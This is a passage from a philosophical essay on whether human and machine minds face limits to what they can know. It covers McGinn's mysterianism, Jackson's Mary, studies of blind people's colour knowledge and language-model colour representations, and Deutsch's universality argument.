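If we apply the argument to neural networks instead of human minds, we can easily show that the structure exists and that it limits what they can compute. The structure is the layers and units, and we can calculate an upper limit on the number of functions that a network built from them can compute. Suppose a network has 10¹² weights and stores each in 16 bits. The weights then have at most 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹³ possible settings, and each setting computes one function. If the inputs are strings of 50 zeros and ones, about as much as six letters of text, there are 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10¹⁵. A function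 that answers yes or no to each input makes about 10¹⁵ choices, so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ such functions. Even if every setting computed a different function, the network could compute only a vanishingly small fraction of them.

But this proves only that there are constraints. Nearly all of the functions that the network misses resemble a record of 10¹⁵ coin tosses, with no pattern that would allow a shorter description, and scientists aren't looking for functions like that. Fodor's argument depends on the constraints ruling out truths that matter, and Vlerick rejects this step. A mind's structure restricts the forms in which it can represent the world. To conclude that the mind is closed to some important truth, we would have to know that the truth can't be represented in any of those forms, even in a roundabout way.

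Fodor does not identify a truth that people cannot conceive. Vlerick doubts that anyone could, since it is hard to see how a person could show that a true theory is inconceivable to people. We can more easily identify the limits of a simple machine, because we can examine it from outside. For example, we know that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or" because we can state and compute that function ourselves. Nobody can use this method to identify a truth that is beyond both people and machines.

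A mind can also have epistemic limits that don't come from missing concepts. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) calls limits from missing concepts semantic, and adds syntactic, abductive and implementational limits. On a natural reading, a mind with a syntactic limit may have every concept a theory uses but be unable to combine them in the required way. A mind with an abductive limit may be able to state the theory but never think of it as a hypothesis, and one with an implementational limit may not have enough memory to hold it. These differences matter in practice for a machine, because extra memory helps with a theory that is too long but not with a missing concept. *Epistemic boundedness* also compares the limits of individuals with those of societies.

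### What the limits of animals show about us

Fodor and Chomsky argue from the structure of minds. McGinn also argues from an analogy with animals. Monkeys cannot conceive of electrons, and human and monkey minds are both biological products with their own strengths and weaknesses, so there may be things that people cannot conceive of. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares this with Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they get light from the sun and have moons. Such an analogy can make a hypothesis worth taking seriously, but not probable.

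Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that monkeys don't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people do understand the questions that McGinn says they cannot answer. According to Kriegel, understanding a question requires understanding its possible answers, so nobody can formulate a problem without being able to formulate its solution.

Dennett makes a similar case with the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. One of its volumes must be the best explanation of consciousness in under 500 pages of short English sentences. He suggests that if we can understand every sentence, we could understand the book.

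The library must contain a best book of this kind, but that book might still be bad. If the true theory needs a concept that nobody can explain in short English sentences, every volume will leave it out. A reader can also understand each line of a proof without understanding the proof. Being able to produce the right sentences means little, as language models show. A typical model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible next token, so in principle it could print Dennett's book by luck, but it could print any of the wrong ones the same way.

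Demircioglu replies by distinguishing two kinds of closure. An animal's closure to a property is linguistic if it depends on the animal's inability to understand questions about that property, and non-linguistic otherwise. Dennett and Kriegel's objection applies only to an analogy with linguistic closure. Demircioglu points to Dennett's own remark that a chimpanzee may readily grasp things that are inaccessible to a dog. If neither animal can ask questions, some difference other than language must explain this, and a similar difference might separate us from some other kind of mind.

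For the sake of argument, Demircioglu grants that people can understand questions about any property. He thinks this takes very little, since "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space–time'?" already counts as a question about space-time. The concession still weakens Kriegel's case, because a child can ask that question by borrowing the physicists' word and will not understand the answer. Kriegel could say that the child doesn't really understand the question, but then it is no longer obvious that we really understand the question about consciousness. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* also defends McGinn by rejecting both Kriegel's objection to the analogy and his direct argument against mysterianism.

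In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn considers whether questions can be out of reach too. In the extreme case, a mind cannot ask the question at all. In the moderate case, it can ask a related question, but only ineptly, like a child who wants to know why Tuesday doesn't follow Sunday. He thinks we are moderately closed to the question about consciousness. We ask how the mind "depends on" or "emerges from" the brain, but we borrow those words from other subjects, such as the liquidity of water. All we have observed is that changes in the brain accompany changes in the mind. We may have no concept for the relation between them.

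This makes us more like the monkey, which supports the analogy, but it weakens another of McGinn's arguments. In 1989 he took our deep bafflement about consciousness as a sign that we might have reached a limit. If we are asking the wrong question, that may be why we are baffled, and we might be able to understand the answer to a better one. McGinn admits that realising what was wrong with our question would put us on the way to answering it.

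Whether a machine can form better questions than we do depends partly on how it learned to form them. A language model can produce fluent questions about consciousness because it was trained on many of ours. If ours are badly formed, its questions are likely to have the same faults.

### McGinn's case on consciousness

Unlike Fodor, McGinn identifies a particular thing that he thinks people cannot understand. Let *P* be the property of the brain that explains how it produces consciousness. McGinn's argument then goes as follows:

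1. Some natural property of the brain, *P*, explains how it produces consciousness.
2. We could form a concept of *P* only through introspection or by studying the brain.
3. Introspection doesn't reveal *P*.
4. We cannot perceive *P* in the brain.
5. We cannot infer *P* from what we do perceive there.
6. So we cannot form a concept of *P*.

He takes the existence of *P* to be nearly undeniable. Brain states cause conscious states, and he finds it implausible that they do so by a miracle, or as a brute fact with no explanation. He compares this with the origin of life, where we assume that some natural process led from inorganic matter to living things, whether or not we can find out what it was. Someone who thinks that basic laws connect brain states with experiences, with nothing further to explain them, will reject the argument at this step.

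The claim about introspection is hard to dispute. Someone with a headache knows how it feels, but the feeling contains no information about nerve cells. Aristotle could introspect as well as anyone, but he thought the heart was the centre of sensation. McGinn's separate argument about the experiences of bats relies on the contested premise that nobody can form a concept of a type of experience without having had it.

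McGinn's argument about perception relies on Kant's view that our senses present things in space. When we learn that water consists of molecules that slide past one another, we can see why it pours, because both the molecules and the pouring are spatial. McGinn doubts that his readers can imagine seeing anything in a brain that would make it equally clear why the brain is conscious. I can't, but this may show only that no explanation would feel satisfying. Vlerick and Boudry accuse him of equivocating between our finding no explanation satisfying and our being unable to form a true theory.

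The argument so far leaves open that we might infer *P*, as physicists inferred the electron. McGinn replies with a principle of homogeneity, which holds that the concepts we infer are of the same kind as our concepts of what we observe. For example, a physiologist who records a voltage spike in a nerve cell may infer that its membrane contains channels that let charged particles through. The channels are too small to see with the naked eye, but they have a size and a location like everything she can see. On McGinn's account, we form theoretical concepts by analogy with things we observe, and *P* is too unlike anything we observe in the brain for us to reach it that way.

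That would be a weak argument by itself, because quantum physics includes properties that resemble nothing we observe. But McGinn also argues more generally that scientists introduce only the properties they need to explain their data, and that every physical event has a purely physical explanation. So a physiologist with only physical data would never need to mention pain. McGinn concludes that she would also never need to mention *P*, the property that explains pain.

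This last step does not follow. A chemist can explain why iron rusts without mentioning magnetism, yet the arrangement of electrons that helps make iron magnetic also affects how it reacts with oxygen. In the same way, *P* could help explain ordinary events in the brain, and scientists might already have a name for it without realising that it also explains consciousness.

Scientists who study consciousness record brain activity and also ask people what they are experiencing, so their data come from introspection as well as perception. In reply to a different objection, McGinn accepts that we can recognise an intelligible connection between concepts that come from different faculties. He gives no clear reason why we could not also invent a new concept to connect them.

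In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), McGinn offered a broader account of human understanding, which Vlerick summarises. He conjectured that people understand something only by identifying its basic parts and the laws by which they combine. He called this way of thinking "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. In physics, for example, objects are made of particles, in grammar sentences are made of words, and in geometry figures are made of points and lines. On this view, if conscious states are not similarly built out of brain states, we cannot understand how they arise. McGinn extended the idea to free will, the self and several other old philosophical problems. Steven Pinker, who is sympathetic to it, says that these problems have a holistic quality that does not suit minds that think by combining parts.

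Vlerick objects that sciences based on statistics, such as economics and epidemiology, do not seem to follow the pattern. Some epidemiological models do build an epidemic out of people who infect one another at given rates. But a study that finds a correlation between smoking and cancer breaks nothing into parts, and we still learn something true from it. McGinn could say that a correlation is not yet an explanation. The conjecture would then limit what we find intelligible, and we could have true theories that do not follow the pattern.

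### Whether a machine could form concepts by another route

McGinn says that a large increase in general intelligence would not help. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still be stumped, so long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. He even suspects that the true theory is fairly simple. If he is right, making a neural network bigger would not be enough to solve the problem, because the network would need to form its concepts differently.

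Whether *P* exists does not depend on who is looking for it, so that part of the argument is the same for any investigator. The part about introspection does depend on the investigator. A machine that is not conscious would have no experiences to introspect, and would know about experience only through human reports. A conscious machine might have an advantage over us, since a program can read the numbers inside its own network, whereas people cannot introspect their own neurons. On McGinn's view, though, reading those numbers would be another way of perceiving a mechanism, and would not show why the mechanism was conscious.

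McGinn's argument about perception applies less well to machines, because it depends on the spatial form of human senses. A network given brain recordings receives lists of numbers, which it need not represent as things arranged in space. It may therefore lack the habit of thought that he blames for our trouble understanding consciousness. But the numbers still come from physical measurements, and changing their format adds no information about consciousness.

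A machine need not obey the principle of homogeneity either, at least in the version about analogy. Evans's Apperception Engine did obey it when adding an unseen third cell to the two it could sense, but the engine worked from templates that people had written. A neural network's internal features don't have to resemble anything in its input, because training adjusts them in whatever way reduces the error.

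The more general version is harder for a machine to escape. If *P* made no difference to any of the data, training would not lead a network to represent it. But that would be a lack of evidence, as with Lewis's swapped worlds, and it would affect every mind that learns by being acted on. If *P* does make a difference, a network might represent it, perhaps in a form that we could not interpret. Neither case shows that people and machines must share a limit on the concepts they can have.

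The CALM conjecture is a claim about human thought, so it does not carry over to machines without further argument. A neural network is built from simple parts that follow rules, but this does not mean that it has to represent everything else that way. A weather map, for example, consists of dots but can show weather that isn't made of dots.

McGinn himself describes a kind of mind that might solve the mind-body problem easily. Our mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection, and he can just about imagine a mind that formed all its concepts the way we form mathematical ones, including its concepts of the brain and consciousness. He suggests that God's mind could be like this, and he leaves open whether the problem is absolutely insoluble. He thinks no mind could solve it if every possible way of forming concepts is tied to perception and introspection, however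 loosely.

Present language models are not much like that mind, because they learn from text by people who formed their concepts in the ordinary human way. A model that combines the vocabulary of neuroscience with that of feelings is doing what philosophers have done for centuries. It may find combinations that they missed, but if people cannot form the right concept, the text it learned from will not contain that concept.

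A program could also search for theories without inferring them from anything. Starting from a fixed list of symbols, it could write out every formula of one symbol, then every formula of two, and so on. No principle of homogeneity would restrict it, because it would not use observations to choose the next formula. The program will eventually reach the true theory of consciousness if that theory can be stated in those symbols, although it would also need some way to recognise it. It will never reach a theory that needs a concept the symbols cannot define, which is Fodor's semantic boundedness again. To be certain that a list of symbols was adequate, we would already have to know what sort of property *P* is.

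## Whether knowing about experience requires having it

A theory of consciousness has to explain experience, and many philosophers think that only someone who has had experiences can understand what experience is. John Locke argued in 1690 that no explanation could give a person born blind the idea of a colour. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) retell his example of a blind man who learns that marigolds are yellow and can repeat this correctly while believing that "yellow" names a texture.

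Thomas Nagel made a similar point about bats in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Bats find their way by shrieking and listening to the echoes, and Nagel assumed that this feels like something to them. He could imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but he learned from this only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat.

McGinn stated the rule that nobody can form a concept of a type of experience without having experiences of that type, and he based a second argument for closure on it. Suppose we had a theory of how a bat's brain produces its sonar experiences. To understand the theory, we would need the concept of those experiences. By McGinn's rule we cannot form that concept, so we could not understand the theory. This argument applies only to experiences unlike our own, so it does not rule out our understanding a theory of how human brains produce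 human experiences.

It is also unclear how alike two experiences must be to count as the same type. Hume admitted that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, so a bat's experience may not be completely alien to humans. But a machine that had never experienced anything would have no similar experience to start from.

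### A machine with no experiences

McGinn says in a footnote that a creature without consciousness would not properly appreciate the mind-body problem, even if it could appreciate other problems. The problem is to explain how brains produce experience, and by his rule such a creature would have no concept of experience.

A machine without experience might still find the property that explains consciousness, which McGinn calls *P*. It could study recordings from a million brains, along with what their owners said at the time, and find a pattern of activity that occurs exactly when people say they are conscious. That pattern might even be *P*. The machine would know that the pattern goes with the word "conscious", but if McGinn is right, it would not grasp what the word stands for, and so could not see that it had explained consciousness.

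The machine could still learn the word "pain" from us. Someone who knows no medicine can ask a doctor about lupus and learn that it is a chronic disease. Similarly, a machine could learn that burns cause pain and that aspirin relieves it. Under the working definition of knowledge, it would know both facts. Anything it still lacked would have to be something that no such sentence conveys.

All of this assumes that the machine has no experiences, which nobody knows how to establish. A conscious machine would have concepts of its own experiences, but if they were very different from ours, it might have as much trouble understanding ours as we have understanding a bat's.

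### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) describes a scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she learns all the physics of light, everything that happens in the eye and brain, and exactly what makes people call tomatoes red. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson's argument goes like this:

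1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact.
4. So there is a fact about colour vision that is not physical.

Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false, though he later changed his mind. For a machine, the second and third steps matter most. A model trained only on text is in a position like Mary's, except that its information is less complete and it may lack even her experience of black and white. If those steps are right, the model is missing a fact that it could not learn from more text.

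Dennett denies the second step. He thinks we cannot imagine knowing every physical fact, so our intuition about Mary is worthless. In his version, someone tries to trick Mary with a blue banana, and she notices at once because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things affect her nervous system. Perhaps she would notice, but if she has to identify the colour from her own reactions, she still seems to be finding out what blue is like.

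David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow deny the third step. They say that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising, remembering and imagining red, much as someone does by learning to ride a bicycle. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* uses the reverse of Mary's situation before her release in an experiment on how people judge such stories. Susan is a painter who can mix a perfect red by instinct but has never studied how colours work.

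If Lewis and Nemirow are right that knowing what an experience is like means having certain abilities, a machine without experience would not necessarily be missing any facts. It might not even need experience to gain those abilities. Lewis thought that sufficiently precise brain surgery could give them to someone who had never seen red. Engineers can already do something similar with neural networks by copying the weights of a network trained on colour photographs into one that has never received a photograph.

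It is hard to say which abilities these are. A phone can recognise red, and an image generator can produce a red square on request, but few people would say that either knows what it is like to see red. Lewis could reply that Mary gains the ability to imagine the experience of red, which differs from the ability to draw a red square. But then a machine that could not have experiences, even imaginary ones, would lack that ability. Humans also pose a problem for the account, because someone looking at two very similar reds knows what each is like but may be unable to tell them apart from memory an hour later.

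Brian Loar accepted that Mary learns something but denied that it is a new fact about the world. A reader might know that Samuel Clemens was born in 1835 without knowing that Mark Twain was. On learning that Twain was too, the reader gains a new way of thinking about the same birth. According to Loar, Mary already knew about the brain state involved in seeing red, and having the experience gives her a new way of thinking about it.

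The Twain example also suggests an objection. The two names pick out the man through different features, since one appeared on his books and his parents gave him the other. If Mary's new concept picks out the brain state by how it feels, then the feeling seems to be a further feature she didn't know about before. Loar answers that her new concept refers to the state directly, not through any feature. Critics doubt that a concept can do this and still explain why Mary seems to learn so much.

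If Loar is right, a machine without experience could represent every fact about colour vision, though not in the way we do after seeing red. It might complete the science of the brain without finding consciousness puzzling. A physicalist could say that it had avoided a confusion, but if Jackson's original argument is right, it would have missed some facts about the world.

### Children who gained their sight

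Nobody can run Jackson's experiment, because nobody knows every physical fact about colour, but some people do gain a sense years after birth. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch could, on gaining sight, tell which was which by looking. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* recounts a modern test with five patients aged between 8 and 17. Surgeons had treated them for cataracts or damaged corneas present from birth, and none of them could see shapes before surgery.

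Within two days of the operation, the patients tried to match simple blocks from a children's toy set. Each felt or looked at one block and then picked it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they used only touch and 92% when they used only sight. When they felt the first block and had to find it by sight, they were right 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three of them later retook the test with new blocks and did much better, one after only five days, without any training in between.

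So they could not immediately recognize by sight a shape they knew by touch. But they may have failed because they could not yet see the blocks properly as solid objects, rather than because of any gap between touch and sight. They could still have matched one seen block with another by comparing corners and edges, which does not require seeing depth.

The patients improved quickly, so neither explanation supports a permanent limit. A network trained on readings from a robot's fingertips would presumably also need some experience with a camera before it could match those readings to images. But shape is an easy case, since both touch and sight can detect it. Without an instrument, a person born blind cannot detect colour through any other sense, so she depends on what other people tell her.

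### What blind people know about appearance

Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has found almost the opposite of what Locke's view of the marigold predicts, which is that people born blind should have little more than a list of memorised colour facts. Kim and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The correlation between the two groups' piles was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink and grey animals, while the blind participants' colour piles had no such pattern.

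Colour was also the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. Kim and colleagues think blind people worked out the other features from the kind of animal. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it has a red breast.

The same laboratory found that blind people know a good deal about how colour works. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues found, for example, that both groups judged two stop signs more likely to share a colour than two cars, because a stop sign's colour serves its function. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says that conversation conveys this kind of understanding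 better than it conveys arbitrary facts about colour.

Blind people also know a lot about seeing and light. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 blind and 22 sighted people to compare the meanings of about 2,000 pairs of verbs, including verbs of seeing such as "peek" and verbs of light such as "shimmer". Both groups distinguished a brief peek from a long stare, and a flash from a steady glow.

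Some of this knowledge seems to play a smaller part in blind people's thinking. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age shared the common impression that red is heavier than yellow, but felt it less strongly than sighted people.

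These studies are good evidence that testimony can convey how colours are related and what they do. Locke could accept all of this and still deny that a blind person knows what yellow looks like, since none of the studies tested that. Blind people are also not a close model of a machine without experience. A person who has never seen still hears, feels heat and has headaches, so she can think of seeing as another experience of that general sort, while the machine would have nothing to compare it with.

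### Models that learned from text

A language model trained only on text has even less sensory experience than a blind person, though it has far more testimony. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, and one object in each pair had a reason to be colourful. For example, fruit candies were paired with mild painkillers, and a fairy tale book with an instruction manual.

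A blind person's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group. Among sighted people the figure was 0.72, and between GPT-4 and either group it was 0.50. When only the difference within each pair was compared, GPT-4's answers correlated fairly well with those of blind people (0.60), but their correlation with sighted people's answers (0.23) was too weak to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 had learned that things meant to attract attention tend to be colourful. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it inferred this from the purposes of objects, as they think blind people do, or relied on the enormous amount of text it was trained on.

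In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested many more concepts, using about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven of the scales had no direct connection with the senses or movement, such as how exciting or pleasant a thing is. Six measured how strongly people experience the thing through a particular sense, including smell and taste. The other five covered actions with a particular part of the body, such as the hands or torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini each rated the words four times, following the instructions given to the human raters.

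Xu and colleagues then asked whether a model agreed with individual people less well than those people agreed with one another. They counted the cases in which they found no evidence that it did:

| Type of scale | Comparisons (four models on each scale) | No evidence that the model did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory, such as pleasantness | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory, such as smell | 24 | 4 |
| Movement, such as use of the torso | 20 | 2 |

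GPT-4 achieved all six successes on the sensory and movement scales. The models may have done poorly on movement because people rarely need to write about it, for example to mention which muscles they used to pick a flower. If so, the models lacked evidence, and better descriptions might supply it.

Xu and colleagues also examined whether training on images helped. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM, assuming that the first model in each pair had learned from images as well as text. The newer models improved most on scales that human raters associate with vision. Differences in that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, and about 26% between the two Google models.

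This is weaker evidence for the value of images than it seems. The newer models differed from the older ones in many ways besides their training on images, and Xu and colleagues say that they only piloted the comparison. Their figures for taste suggest that something besides images contributed to the improvement. GPT-3.5 agreed with people about taste less than people agreed with one another, by 2.79 standard deviations, but for GPT-4 the gap was only 0.05. This improvement was larger than the one for vision, even though GPT-4 had no taste input and human ratings for taste and vision are almost unrelated.

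Xu and colleagues classify GPT-4 as a model trained on images, whereas Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text. If Xu and colleagues are right about that version, its answers about fairy tale books do not reliably show what a model can learn from language alone. Many tests of commercial models have this problem because developers publish little about how the models were trained.

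### Colour inside a network

A model's ratings depend on how it answers questions, but researchers can also examine the numbers inside it. They often compare these with CIELAB, a system that gives every colour three coordinates, so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) recounts earlier findings that models trained only on text had partly reproduced this arrangement in their internal representations, with red nearer to orange than to green.

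Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, measured how strong the resemblance is. They gave five text-only models thousands of colour descriptions, such as "dark green" and "dull teal". At every layer, they compared the distances between the model's representations of the descriptions with the distances in CIELAB, scoring a perfect match as 1. With English descriptions, the best layer in each model scored only between 0.20 and 0.26 in samples of 122 colours. The score then fell towards the final layer, where the model predicts the next word.

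The models agreed better across languages. When Loyola and colleagues compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages, scores at the first stage ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, though they also fell in later layers. The researchers conclude that the models learned how people talk about colour rather than how colours look. However, most of the languages tested are European, and their speakers have similar eyes, so vision may also explain part of the shared pattern.

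The low scores are partly due to the descriptions. The best scores were 0.31 to 0.41 when a description contained a basic colour word such as "red", and 0.07 to 0.10 when it did not. People would also find it hard to place "shark skin" exactly on a colour chart. A simple classifier applied to one of the early layers of Mistral-7B could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, so a low score does not mean that the information is missing. The model's representations also encode many other things about the phrases, which affect the distances between them.

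Training on images may bring a network closer to human judgements. *Beyond Color Geometry* describes a comparison of sixteen networks in which CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, most closely matched the fine detail of people's judgements of colour similarity. Loyola and colleagues included one model trained on images, but they say how far its language training overrides what it learned from pictures is an open question.

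A model's knowledge of colour is already good enough for some purposes. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, used GPT-4's estimates of which colours people associate with which concepts to choose palettes for charts. Readers understood the charts, in some cases better than charts based on human ratings. However, Savchuk (2025), in *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue*, describes an experiment in which people and a text-only model were asked for the colour of anger, the number three and the made-up word "gricker", and reports that direct perception may be key to reasoning about colour.

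### Why matching our judgements is not enough

Even if a future model matched human judgements of colour perfectly, this would not show that it experienced colour. Loyola and colleagues checked their method by using the CIELAB coordinates themselves as the representations, and these scored highly, as they should. A table of these coordinates captures how colours are related about as well as anything can, but nobody thinks the table experiences colour.

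Locke had noticed a similar problem with people. He suggested that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. Both men would have learned to call the marigold yellow, so they would never discover the difference. This is like Lewis's swapped properties, though colour offers a better chance of detecting the swap. Vivid yellow is lighter than vivid violet, so a man whose experiences of them were exchanged might give odd answers about which looks brighter. But this test assumes that he has experiences, and only helps us work out which experience goes with which colour.

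A model's own words are no better as evidence. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the colours of instruction manuals, its explanation began "Most I've seen". If it learned only from text, it had never seen one. The model had learned to write about manuals as people do. A poor match with human judgements would not show that a machine had no experiences either, since a bat presumably has experiences but would do badly on all of these tests.

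Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a test that tries to avoid the problem of imitation. Researchers would keep a machine from learning anything people have said about consciousness, then see whether it came up with ideas such as a mind that outlives its body. If it began to wonder how its circuits could produce experience, it would have arrived at the mind-body problem by itself. On McGinn's view, a creature without consciousness could not properly do that. The test would be hard to run on a language model, because people mention feelings in almost everything they write. A machine that failed the test might still be conscious, as dogs presumably are even though they would fail it too.

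## Whether tools, language and universal computation remove the limits

A physicist born blind can calculate how far a prism bends red and blue light, so she can have a correct theory of something she cannot picture. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn overlooks this possibility when he argues that people can never explain consciousness. If a mind can state and use a true theory without ever finding it intelligible, its knowledge can go beyond what it can imagine. Tools might then extend its knowledge much further, and the physicist David Deutsch thinks they could extend it to anything that has an explanation.

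### True theories that make no sense

Whether a theory is true depends on how it relates to the world, and whether it makes sense to someone depends on how it relates to that person's mind. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that a mind can be in any of four predicaments:

- It can produce the true theory, and the theory makes sense to it.
- It cannot produce the true theory, which would make no sense to it anyway.
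- It cannot produce the true theory, but a false one makes sense to it.
- It can produce the true theory, but the theory never makes sense to it.

Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy made sense to people for centuries, so feeling that you understand a theory doesn't guarantee that it is true. McGinn would agree, since he thinks many philosophers of mind are comfortable with false theories. The predicament he allegedly missed is the last one.

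*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) uses the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, as an example of something we can reason about without picturing it. Each corner of a cube can be written as a list of three numbers, each 0 or 1. A tesseract's corners are lists of four, such as (0, 1, 1, 0), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one number. Four edges meet at each corner and every edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

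Quantum mechanics is a more important example, because it describes the actual world. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes. The theory assigns each route a number called an amplitude, and the chance of detecting the particle is the square of the sum of the amplitudes. (Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, but this example uses real ones.) If the amplitudes are ½ and −½, the particle arrives a quarter of the time when one route is blocked. When both are open, the amplitudes cancel and it never arrives. This is baffling if you imagine the particle as a tiny ball that takes one route or the other. Richard Feynman said he could safely say that "nobody understands quantum mechanics", but experiments agree with the calculation.

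Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of treating the difficulty of making sense of something as evidence that we cannot reach the true theory of it. He writes that the link between mind and brain is "numbingly difficult to make sense of" and bewildering to think about, and he concludes that the true theory is out of reach. But physicists have theories that they also find bewildering, and McGinn himself accepts that people have access to the strange theories of modern physics.

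The accusation fits these passages from his 1993 book better than it fits his 1989 paper. In that paper, he argued that neither introspection, perception nor inference could give us the concept of the property that explains consciousness. That argument is about what we can represent and needs a separate answer. Still, Vlerick and Boudry are right that bafflement is weak evidence that we cannot find a theory.

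It is unclear what it would mean for a neural network to find a theory intelligible, so for machines the more useful question is what they can represent. But intuition is still useful in practice. Boudry and colleagues point out that an expert in quantum mechanics can often tell that an answer is wrong before calculating anything, which saves her from trying many approaches that would fail. A machine without anything like this intuition might have a true theory but be slow to work out its consequences.

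### Extending a mind

People cannot see X-rays or hear ultrasound, but instruments convert both into something we can perceive. Boudry and colleagues argue that we have extended our thinking in much the same way. Writing stores more than anyone can remember. Nobody can work out the behaviour of the climate in their head, but a computer can do it with equations people wrote. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

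We can also combine these aids. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, which had once been hard to understand. Newton had explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannon on a mountain that fires a ball so fast that it never lands. A person who understands cannonballs can therefore get some idea of orbits, and from there some idea of atoms. The solar system comparison eventually fails, and physics students have to replace it with something better, but it helps them start learning about atoms.

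Because new aids can build on old ones, Boudry and colleagues see no point at which the process has to end. They expect each advance to take more effort than the last, but they don't expect progress to stop at a fixed limit. They think the burden of proof belongs to those who claim a permanent limit. To show that people will never explain consciousness, McGinn would have to show that no possible combination of aids, including ones nobody has invented, would bring us any closer. He would need to know a good deal about consciousness to do that, which is impossible according to his own theory.

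Chomsky's reply to Deutsch, that something infinite can still have limits, applies here too. In school geometry, you can draw as many lines and circles as you like with a straightedge and compass, and use each new point to draw more, but no sequence of steps, however long, will divide a 60-degree angle into three equal parts. Every such construction amounts to ordinary arithmetic and square roots, which cannot solve the cubic equation needed for a 20-degree angle. Someone who marks two points on the straightedge can divide the angle easily.

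The example partly supports Boudry and colleagues. Mathematicians could prove the limit only because they had a complete list of the tools and an exact description of what they couldn't construct, and McGinn has neither. But the limit already existed before Pierre Wantzel published the proof in 1837, even though geometers had been inventing new constructions for two thousand years with no sign of running out. So our failure to see a limit to human knowledge is weak evidence that there is none. Boudry and colleagues say they can't rule one out.

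An engineer can specify every tool a machine has, such as a language model with a particular search engine and programming language, and then try to prove that this combination cannot do something. But another engineer might make a small addition that makes the task possible, just as adding two marks to a straightedge makes it possible to trisect any angle with a compass and straightedge.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

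Deutsch thinks there is no limit to find. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues roughly as follows:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. A computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. Human brains are computers of this kind.
4. So people can think anything that any other thinker can, apart from differences in speed and memory.

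He says technology can remove those remaining differences, so we have no reason to fear that machines will one day be to us as we are to insects. He made the same point about aliens in *The Deutsch Files II*, an interview with Naval (2024). Their computers might be faster than ours and have more memory, he said, but there is nothing else for them to be better at.

In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch argues that a program can imitate anything a physical object does, as precisely as we like. A brain is a physical object, so a machine should be able to do whatever a brain does. If he is right about the physics, artificial reasoners as a class need not know less than people do.

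That would not mean either could know everything. As The Deep Dish's *Book review the beginning of infinity* says, someone could hack a Game Boy to run any program, and it still wouldn't write poetry or explore the cosmos. Deutsch therefore adds a second requirement, the ability to create new explanations. He thinks a mind either has this ability or lacks it, and that a mind with it can explain anything that has an explanation. He believes people have it and a true artificial intelligence would too, but in 2019 he thought no existing AI did.

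The second requirement matters because being able to run every program does not help you find the right one. Suppose the true theory of some phenomenon is a program of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short text message. Any universal computer can run it and produce accurate predictions. But a reasoner that isn't given the program has to find it among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, or roughly 10³⁰¹, almost all of which are useless.

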